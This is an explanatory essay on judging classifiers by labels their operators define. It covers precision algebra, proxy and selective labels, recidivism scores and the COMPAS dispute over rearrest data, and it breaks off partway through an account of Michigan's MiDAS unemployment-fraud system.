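# Judging an AI system by labels its own operator defines

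## What labels are and how an institution can shape them

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Welfare agencies use classifiers to pick out benefit claims that may be fraudulent, courts use them to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and social networks use them to find posts that break their rules. To measure how well a classifier works, an evaluator takes a set of cases, looks up the recorded answer for each, and counts how often the program's output matches it. The recorded answer is called the *label*. The set of labels the evaluator treats as correct is called the *ground truth*, even if some of them are wrong.

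The organisation that runs a classifier often produces the labels used to judge it. For example, an agency decides which claims were fraudulent, and a platform decides which posts broke its rules. The same happens with police gunshot detectors, military targeting systems and AI companies that grade their own models. An *institutional label* comes from the operator or from a body that depends on the operator. An *independent label* comes from people who have no stake in the result and who use a definition the operator does not control. If an agency uses institutional labels and reports that its system is 95% accurate, it is reporting that the system agrees with the agency 95% of the time. That agreement may be good or very poor evidence that the system works, depending on how the agency made its labels.

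### How a classifier is scored

Suppose an agency runs a fraud classifier over 20,000 benefit claims, and suppose for now that someone knows exactly which 500 are fraudulent. The classifier flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent and 700 are honest. Each of the 20,000 claims belongs in one of four cells, which make up the *confusion matrix*.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 700 (false positives) |
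| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 18,800 (true negatives) |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that the system flags, here 700 out of 19,500, or about 3.6%.

These figures can give very different impressions of the same system. The agency could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 4% even though seven in ten of the people it accuses are innocent. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The classifier gets 95.5% of claims right (19,100 of 20,000), but a program that never flagged anybody would get 97.5% right.

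The classifier determines only which row a claim falls in, so someone else has to determine the column, and all the metrics depend on that person's work.

### The label and the thing meant

In real life, the agency has a list of the claims its caseworkers closed as fraud, but no list exists of the 500 claims that were actually fraudulent.

Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, draws on a two-year stay in a European image-processing laboratory where researchers worked on saliency detection, the task of finding the part of a picture that first draws the eye. Progress in the field had stalled because people disagree about what draws the eye, so nobody could score an algorithm. In 2007 another team got past this by redefining the task as finding the *one object* that first attracts attention. They gathered 130,099 images, kept the 20,840 that they judged to contain a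 single such object, asked three people to draw a rectangle around it, and discarded the images on which the rectangles overlapped too little. About 13,000 remained. Researchers could now score algorithms for precision and recall, on a set of images from which the team had removed most of the room for disagreement.

The team did nothing underhand in building the database, because the field needed a benchmark. But researchers usually design an algorithm on one part of such a database and test it on the other, so an algorithm that has learned the labellers' conventions gets a high score for following them. In a later essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton argues that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied and defined.

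*Validity* is the fit between a label and what it is meant to measure. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts the quantity that people think it predicts. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, draw on the social sciences, where researchers separate a construct (intelligence, social class, the risk that somebody will reoffend) from its operationalization, the observable quantity that stands in for it. In one of their examples, American insurers and hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but many of their models predicted future costs instead. Patients who have trouble getting to a doctor cost less than equally sick patients who do not, so even a model that forecast costs perfectly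 could choose the wrong patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, a smaller share than the state of health in the United States would suggest.

Cost is a *proxy label* here, a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which has to be argued for with several kinds of evidence, and they warn against relying on agreement between measures that share the same source. Two recidivism scores based on arrests will probably agree with each other, but their agreement gives no information about crimes that never led to an arrest.

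The most systematic treatment is *Ground(less) Truth* by Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023). They write Y* for the outcome that the decision-maker cares about and Y for the proxy in the database. Any predictive tool then contains two models. The prediction model predicts Y from the facts of a case, and developers can test it on data they held back. The measurement model links Y to Y*, and nobody can test it that way because Y* is not in the data. Often developers never write the measurement model down and just train on Y, which assumes that Y and Y* are the same.

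Guerdan and colleagues list five ways for that assumption to fail. Outcome measurement error is the plain case, in which the proxy differs systematically from the target. The other four arise when somebody's decision affects the outcome:

- Intervention effects: a social worker steps in, the child comes to no harm, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm.
- Selective labels: the outcome is on record only for some decisions.
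- Selection bias: past decisions depended on the features of the case, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the records.
- Confounding: something that nobody wrote down influenced both the decision and the outcome.

In the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues, people imagine a model that predicts the proxy without error and consider what worries remain. For a fraud classifier trained on caseworkers' findings, a large worry remains, because such a model would reproduce every mistaken finding and still score 100%.

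Fairness checks have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a firm that screens applicants by predicting the performance reviews they would get. If its managers mark down some groups unfairly, the model can still pass a standard fairness test, because the test uses those biased reviews as the correct answers.

*Selective labels* are labels that exist only for cases the institution chose to act on or investigate. They matter here because operators often decide for themselves which cases to pursue. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company as a graduate student. The repayment record showed who was right when the loan officer had approved a loan the model would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan the model would have approved. Lakkaraju and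 colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example: a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the problem is harder when the judge saw something that is missing from the file, and the paper's results then narrow the answer to a range.

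### Four choices an operator controls

An institution that labels its own cases decides what the category means, which cases to check, who checks them, and how to handle unresolved cases. Each decision can change the classifier's score without changing its quality.

An institution can shape labels through how it defines the categories. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) report a nonpolitical example in *Position*. A team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then merged the 14 kinds into 5, keeping the same pixels, and a newly trained model got 92%. Neither scheme is wrong, and which one is better depends on whether five categories are enough to land a rover safely.

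Sometimes the looser definition is harder to defend. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examines the research that American prosecutors cite to support police "drug recognition experts", officers who examine a driver and name the type of drug involved. The federal road safety agency that had adapted the method for national use also sponsored or funded the studies, which did not involve AI. One study reported 94% accuracy, but it counted a prediction as correct if the laboratory found any drug other than alcohol, so an officer who named a stimulant got credit when the blood contained a depressant.

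**The cases that get checked.** If the agency with the 20,000 claims investigates only those the classifier flags, it never discovers the 200 frauds the classifier missed. Its records show 300 frauds, all of them caught, so recall appears to be 100% instead of 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that a study that gives the definitive test only to patients who were positive on the new one would overstate the new test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall. An evaluator can also drop cases after checking them. Another of the police studies reported that laboratory analysis supported 83.5% of the officers' decisions. Kane found that this calculation left out wrong predictions, and that the officers had correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for only 43% of the subjects.

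*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits a labeller's error into three parts: the difficulty of the case, the labeller's own stable tendencies, and momentary slips from tiredness or distraction. Getting a second opinion works well for correcting slips but does much less to correct a tendency that both reviewers share. Two caseworkers with the same training, manager and targets may well share one.

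What the reviewer has seen also matters. Radiologists worry about diagnostic review bias, which occurs when the person reading the definitive scan already knows the result of the test being evaluated and searches harder because of it. They also worry about incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. Pavlou and colleagues note that incorporation bias inflates the accuracy figures. A fraud investigator who opens a file because the classifier flagged it is exposed to both biases.

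An institution can shape its labels by deciding how to count unanswered or uncontested cases. A widely used practice dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers put every mushroom of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class, and Högberg and colleagues note that nobody can now tell which ones those were. That was the cautious choice for anyone planning to eat the mushrooms. In other settings, the choice can make a test look better. Pavlou and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of heart scans, some of which were unreadable. When the analysts counted unreadable scans against the test, it scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under the other conventions they tried, it scored between 0.96 and 0.99. A public agency faces a similar choice when a claimant never answers its letter, as does a vendor when a customer never reports a mistake.

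### Recorded precision and true precision

Algebra shows how far the operator's records can differ from the truth. Let *p* be true precision, the share of flags that are right. Let *c* be the *unrecorded error share*, the share of wrong flags that the records count as right. Assume, generously, that the records count every correct flag as right.

Out of N flags, pN are right and go down as right. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and a share c of those goes down as right as well. Add the two groups, divide by N, and recorded precision *a* is

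a = p + c(1 − p)

In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 flags are right, so p is 30%. If the agency's own staff review each flag and uphold 60% of the wrong ones, they count 420 wrong flags as successes along with the 300 right ones. The agency then records 720 successes in 1,000, a precision of 72%.

Suppose instead that there is no review, and a flag counts as right unless somebody complains. If people report only 5% of the wrong flags, then c is 95%, and 665 of the 700 wrong flags are recorded as right. Recorded precision is 96.5% only because most errors go unreported. The classifier is the same as before, and its true precision is still 30%.

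Nobody can work backwards from a to p without knowing c. Every row of this table gives the same published figure.

| True precision (p) | Unrecorded error share (c) | Recorded precision (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 0% | 96.5% |
| 93% | 50% | 96.5% |
| 65% | 90% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

Recorded precision is an upper bound on true precision, since p can never exceed a under the assumption above. Anyone who knows c can calculate p as (a − c)/(1 − c), but a rough estimate of c is not enough. If a is 96.5%, a c of 94% implies a true precision of about 42%, while a c of 96% implies 12.5%.

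Epidemiologists have had a more general version of this correction since 1978, because they face the same problem whenever a medical test is imperfect. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes it. This version also allows for true cases that the records miss. Such cases arise here when reviewers sometimes reject a correct flag, and then a can fall below p. In the paper's worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The correction therefore needs a fair amount of outside evidence about the error rates. For an AI system, that evidence could come from a random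 audit, in which reviewers check cases drawn by chance, regardless of the scores the system gave them.

### When the operator is the right judge

Institutional labels still have value, and an outsider's labels are not always better, because the institution often has the best information. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who sees a patient's test results in real time and a social worker who hears details over the phone. The model receives none of this information, and an outside reviewer who works from the paper file may miss it too. If that reviewer disagrees with the social worker, the social worker could well be right.

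Sometimes no independent standard exists. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study treated the surgeons' decision to operate as the correct answer, although the surgeons had looked at the same scans. Pavlou and colleagues call this reasonable given the lack of an alternative. Even an independent ground truth depends on somebody's choices. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the scores.

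Some categories are the operator's to define. Whether a post breaks a platform's rule on nudity depends on what the platform's rule is, so a removal is not an error just because an outsider has a different idea of decency. The law defines fraud, however, and a welfare agency cannot redefine it to suit its software. Even a platform has authority only over the definition. Once it has written the rule, how many of its removals fit the rule is a question of fact, and the formula applies with p as the share that do. A platform that counts every removal without an appeal as correct will get the same inflated figure as the agency that waits for complaints.

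## Recidivism scores judged by rearrest

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. American judges consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and sometimes when sentencing. Parole boards and probation officers also use them, as do courts and prisons in Britain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of Americans live in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools.

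Most of the tools are simple. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that the tools in use mostly rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American example, adds up points for nine factors. Tools across the field typically use age, criminal history and pending charges.

### Where the right answers come from

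No court has a list of the crimes its defendants went on to commit. It can find out whether the police arrested them again, so developers usually train and test their scores on rearrest within a fixed period, often two years. Rearrest has real merits as a label. Researchers with access to the files can check it, and the police who create it do not answer to the company that sells the score or to the judge who reads it. (For defendants who stay in jail there is no outcome to check, an instance of selective labels.)

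An arrest depends on the police as well as on the suspect. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) describe how only some offences lead to an arrest. Victims and witnesses report some offences, while officers find others, such as drug possession and drunk driving, by looking for them. An officer who finds an offence may make an arrest, issue a fine or give a warning. The same process determined the defendant's earlier arrests, which most scores use as an input.

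Suppose two people each commit 20 minor offences before they are scored and another 20 over the next few years. The police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives, and for one in twenty where the second lives. When they are scored, the first has four arrests and the second has one, so the first gets the higher risk score. Over the next few years, the police arrest the first person four more times and the second once more. An evaluator who checks the scores against these later arrests will conclude that they ranked the two people correctly, although both committed the same number of offences.

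A common argument for the tools' fairness misses this problem. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that evaluators have declared many rearrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. This argument doesn't apply to the two people in the example, because their arrest records differ.

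### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered its questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software rated their risk of recidivism from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of these scores, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth. They had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. They treated medium and high scores (5 and above) as a flag.

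| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Northpointe's researchers replied that unequal error rates are not evidence of bias. They pointed out that the tool's precision, the share of flagged defendants who were rearrested, was about the same for both groups. They also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores and found a larger disparity, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high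 risk.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added a measure that does not depend on how common rearrest is. This measure, the likelihood ratio, is recall divided by the false positive rate, and it gives the factor by which a flag raises the odds of rearrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica also argued that Northpointe was judging the test from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

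Algebra explains why each side could find numbers in its favour. Let *b* be the share of a group that the police rearrest, *v* the precision and *r* the recall. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags rbN. These make up a share v of all its flags, so it must also have made rbN(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing by the (1 − b)N people with no rearrest gives

false positive rate = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

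If two groups have the same precision and the same recall, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false positive rate. Several research teams proved results of this kind after the dispute, and many people took them to mean that the gap ProPublica found followed arithmetically from the groups' different rearrest rates.

The term *b* comes from police records, and neither side disputed it. ProPublica was independent of Northpointe and hostile to its conclusions, but it took its definition of recidivism, a new arrest within two years, from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. Northpointe's 2009 validation study had likewise counted arrests that led to a charge. A "false positive" in ProPublica's table is therefore a person with a medium or high score and no new arrest on file, who may still have committed a crime.

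The reporters also assembled the data incorrectly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that their mistake inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The correction changed who belonged in the sample but not what the label meant.

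### Allowing for offences nobody saw

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask how much unseen offending would overturn each side's conclusions. They call people who reoffend without being rearrested "hidden recidivists". The share of a group who are hidden recidivists is α, which equals the true reoffending rate minus the recorded one. Because α is unknown, they vary it to see how each metric changes.

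Take 600 people whom the police did not rearrest, of whom the tool had flagged 180. The recorded false positive rate is 180/600, or 30%. Now suppose that 60 of the 600 did reoffend, unseen. Only 540 people are true negatives, and the false positive rate depends on how many of the 60 the tool had flagged:

- If it had flagged all 60, then 120 flags were wrong, and the true rate is 120/540, or 22.2%.
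- If it had flagged 18 of them (30%), then 162 flags were wrong, and the true rate is still 30%.
- If it had flagged none, then all 180 flags were wrong, and the true rate is 180/540, or 33.3%.

If n people are not rearrested, and f of them are flagged and h of them are hidden recidivists, the true false positive rate lies between (f − h)/(n − h) and f/(n − h), as long as h is no larger than either f or n − f. The recorded rate is too high if the tool flags hidden recidivists more often than other people with no rearrest, which any useful tool should do. True recall can also be higher or lower than recorded. True precision cannot be lower than recorded, because every flagged hidden recidivist is a correct flag that was counted as wrong.

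To apply this to COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete, so that α measures the extra hidden offending among white defendants. They call these simplifications implausible in practice, and their supplement drops the second. They then set α at 0.12, which makes the true reoffending rate of white defendants equal to the recorded rate of Black defendants. If different rearrest rates fully explained ProPublica's finding, the disparities should disappear at this value, but they grew for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists.

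Suppose that 12% of the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's data, about 294 people, reoffended without being rearrested. Suppose also that COMPAS had flagged 52% of them, the same share as among the white defendants whom the police did rearrest. Then about 154 of the 349 apparent false positives among white defendants were correct. Their false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%, further below the 45% for Black defendants. Their precision would rise from 59% to 77%, compared with 63% for Black defendants, so the two groups would no longer have the near-equal precision that Northpointe relied on.

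Distributing the hidden recidivists differently could narrow either gap, but not both. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS flagged fewer than about 23% of the hidden white recidivists, while the true gap in missed reoffenders is smaller only if COMPAS flagged more than about 52% of them.

Two other defences of COMPAS proved just as sensitive. Northpointe's researchers had cited its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. On the records, this is about 0.69 for both races. With α at 0.12, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Other critics of ProPublica had relied on calibration, which means that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test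 of calibration, but 20 hidden recidivists, all white defendants with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail. Fogliato and colleagues thought that pattern too contrived, so they also limited the hidden share at each score and found that 30 hidden recidivists were then enough.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built their own from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. When they tested it on 55,031 offenders, they found the same apparent overestimate. That overestimate could disappear with an α of just 0.03. In a second test, it disappeared if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. With enough hidden offending (an α above about 0.13), the tool might be underestimating white offenders' risk. A commission that lowered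 white offenders' scores to match the arrest records could therefore be adding an error.

These results show that small amounts of missing data, well within what one might expect of arrest records, can reverse a finding of fairness or of bias. They do not establish how large α is. The ranges are wide because the method assumes almost nothing about who escapes arrest, and some of the extreme cases are unlikely.

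### Arrests for violent crime

Defenders of arrest data can make a good reply by looking only at violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) set out the argument in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* before testing it. When American victims describe their attackers in surveys, the racial mix roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violence. Several earlier studies found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than white ones. Officers also have much less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones. On this view, violent arrests are close to a racially neutral sample of violent offences.

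Fogliato and colleagues measured how often an arrest followed a reported incident, using reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
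| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The arrest rate was higher for white offenders in every category, though only slightly for rape. Much of the difference is geographic. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. When Fogliato and colleagues compared offenders within states, the average gap fell to about 6 percentage points for both kinds of assault, 11 for robbery, and 2 for rape and murder.

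They also ran a regression that controlled for weapons, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender, and other circumstances. White offenders were still more likely to be arrested for robbery and, very slightly, for assault, with no significant difference for rape or murder. But the size and even the sign of the race coefficient changed with the subset of crimes they analyzed, so they warn against reading it as "the effect of race". They offer two possible explanations for the overall pattern. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and Black communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less.

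For robbery and assault, more of the recidivists who are not rearrested may be Black. The COMPAS reanalysis assumed the opposite when it placed the extra hidden recidivists among white defendants. The pattern for drug crimes is also reversed, since surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested. No single racial adjustment can correct arrest data, because the right adjustment for drug offences would make the figures for robbery worse.

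The results don't support the defence either. Even if race made no difference, a score trained on violent rearrests would rate a future rapist as a lower risk than a future aggravated assailant with the same chance of reoffending, because the police make arrests for about a quarter of the rapes they know about and over half of the aggravated assaults. It would also underestimate risk in Memphis compared with Nashville. These arrest rates exclude crimes the police didn't know about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to the national victim survey.

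### More information, worse predictions

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the label is poor, adding data about each defendant can make a risk score worse. A model with more inputs will usually predict rearrest better but may predict offending less well.

Suppose, for example, that people in every neighbourhood commit six offences a year on average, and that the police make an arrest for half of all offences in neighbourhood A but only a fifth in neighbourhood B. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested twice last year. The person from A probably committed about four offences, and the person from B about ten. If people also tend to move halfway back towards the average from one year to the next, we should expect about five offences next year from the person in A and eight from the person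 in B, but 2.5 arrests for the person in A and only 1.6 for the person in B.

A model given only past arrests assigns the two people the same score. If it is also given the neighbourhood, it ranks the person from A as the greater risk, because people from A are arrested more often. That person is more likely to be rearrested, but not more likely to commit a crime. An evaluator who has only arrest records will see the new ranking as an improvement.

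Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general condition under which adding an input does harm. In the simplest version, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added input is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

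They then looked at 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Because the county had no record of actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how district and offending are related. The simpler model predicted offending better when, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend. The larger model predicted it better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulations cannot show which assumption holds in that county.

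Their second case did have a measure of the true outcome. They used the health data behind the finding that models of medical cost miss patients in need, and trained two models to predict cost. One had 128 inputs, and the other had 150 because it added demographics and past spending. The model with fewer inputs identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, at every programme size they tried.

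Courts would have difficulty detecting a harmful input in practice because the test requires data on offending. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* raises a similar worry about a British prison tool that adds police intelligence to arrest data. If the intelligence is racially biased, it adds to the bias already in the arrests.

### Comparing several outcomes

Another defence is to accept that every proxy is flawed and test the score against several. Doing well on several is better evidence than doing well on one, but the advantage depends on how much their flaws differ.

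Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the offences missing from arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They used national surveys of drug use and of crime victims to estimate how often the police arrest people of a given race, sex and age for a given offence. They then divided the number of arrests by this rate to estimate total offences. For example, if 5% of offences lead to arrest, ten arrests imply about 200 offences. They assigned the unseen offences at random within each group, with more going to people who had more arrests, and then calculated four real risk scores for a sample of 10,000 people.

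When Zilka and colleagues compared Black and white people with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, depending on the tool. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points. The scale for violent arrest did better than the one for any arrest, but its gap still grew from 0.9 to 4.7 points. The offending estimates rest on national surveys applied to one county and on guesses about who committed the unseen crimes. The gap between Black and white people persisted when the researchers varied those guesses. For Hispanic people, the gap did not grow in the main analysis, and the results were unstable. Because the method compares people's past records, it tests what goes into the scores more directly than it tests their forecasts.

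Catalonia's prisons, which have run a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, use a stricter outcome than rearrest. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a person counts as a recidivist only if a court sentences them to prison again and they enter prison within five years of release. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a prison sentence. Applying the definition takes work, because some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program, had sentencing specialists correct its mistakes until its labels matched theirs, and labelled 17,542 releases, of which 39% ended in recidivism.

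A prison sentence is better evidence of a crime than an arrest, but it still requires somebody to catch the offender, so it misses people who reoffend undetected. An external audit in 2024 found that RisCanvi missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The European Union's AI Act classifies recidivism tools as high-risk systems, which must show an appropriate level of accuracy and guard against feedback loops. Singh and Castillo argue that rearrest labels can create such loops.

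Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as whether a defendant turns up in court. They describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had made judges' bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. This is some of the best evidence for risk scores, because the result does not depend on whom the police chose to arrest. However, a tool that predicts missed court dates may not predict crimes such as robbery.

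Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that field studies rarely discuss how the recorded outcomes came about, and that the evidence is too weak to show which tools predict best. One systematic review found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American tools, which found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who developed them.

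Researchers have become more careful about the rearrest label, even when they have no better one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the COMPAS data to examine whether recidivism models do more than pick out people under 25. It uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending only for illustration, and states that it does not recommend building tools on that label.

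The label also matters in the dispute over fairness rules. Critics say that forcing a score to treat racial groups alike makes it less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the supposed loss is in accuracy at predicting rearrest. If the arrest data are racially skewed, a rule that makes the score fit them less closely could make it fit actual offending better. They are right that lower accuracy on rearrest does not prove that a tool has become worse at predicting crime. But showing that it has improved would require knowing who commits the crimes that never lead to an arrest, and they themselves say that reliable data on this do not exist.

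## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the re-examination of its cases

In Michigan, a single agency ran a fraud detection system, decided which of the system's accusations were right, and collected the penalties. The labels for recidivism scores at least come from the police, who are separate from the courts that use the scores.

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million replacement for a 30-year-old mainframe. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud accusation, record a finding of guilt and start collecting money from the claimant without any employee looking at the case. The agency later reviewed these cases and withdrew most of its findings, so its original labels can be compared with the results of that review.

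### From a data mismatch to a finding of fraud

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor programmed, and did not learn from data. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how these rules worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued in a lawsuit by five claimants.

The process began when a claimant's account did not match an employer's. Some mismatches were real disagreements, such as whether a worker had quit or been laid off. Others arose because employers reported wages by the quarter while claimants reported them by the week. The agency sometimes divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every week, so claimants who truthfully reported earning nothing in a week without work appeared to be hiding income. Undark's *Government's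 Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives an example from a lawsuit. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency claimed that he had earned $723.62 in each week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, it recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If they did answer, certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if they also indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest error.

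A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations and suggested telling claimants clearly that they had to complete the form. The agency automated the decision anyway, and its new questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

After the finding, claimants received a bill for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent demands for payment and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished the wages of people who still owed money.

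### Why the agency's records hid the errors

If nobody appealed a fraud finding within 30 days, it became final and the agency closed the case, so the original accusation became the case's label without any new evidence.

Many people did not appeal because they did not know they had been accused. MiDAS examined claims from as far back as 2007, and it posted many of its notices to online accounts that people had little reason to check once their benefits ended. Other notices went to old addresses. The post office returned several of the agency's letters to Kristen Mendyk as undeliverable, while the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Steve Gray, who ran a law clinic for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that some people first learned of the problem when they saw money missing from their pay or tax refund. People also struggled to reach the agency by phone, and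 the state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered, according to Undark.

Claimants were sometimes partly responsible. Cahoo had agreed to receive notices online, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails and not reading its letters. But some people who did reply were still recorded as not replying. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a judge's 2015 decision to reverse a finding against Nathan Gazza. He had faxed his form to the agency, but MiDAS could not read faxes that staff had scanned into another system.

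A timely appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 bill on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency declared its findings void.

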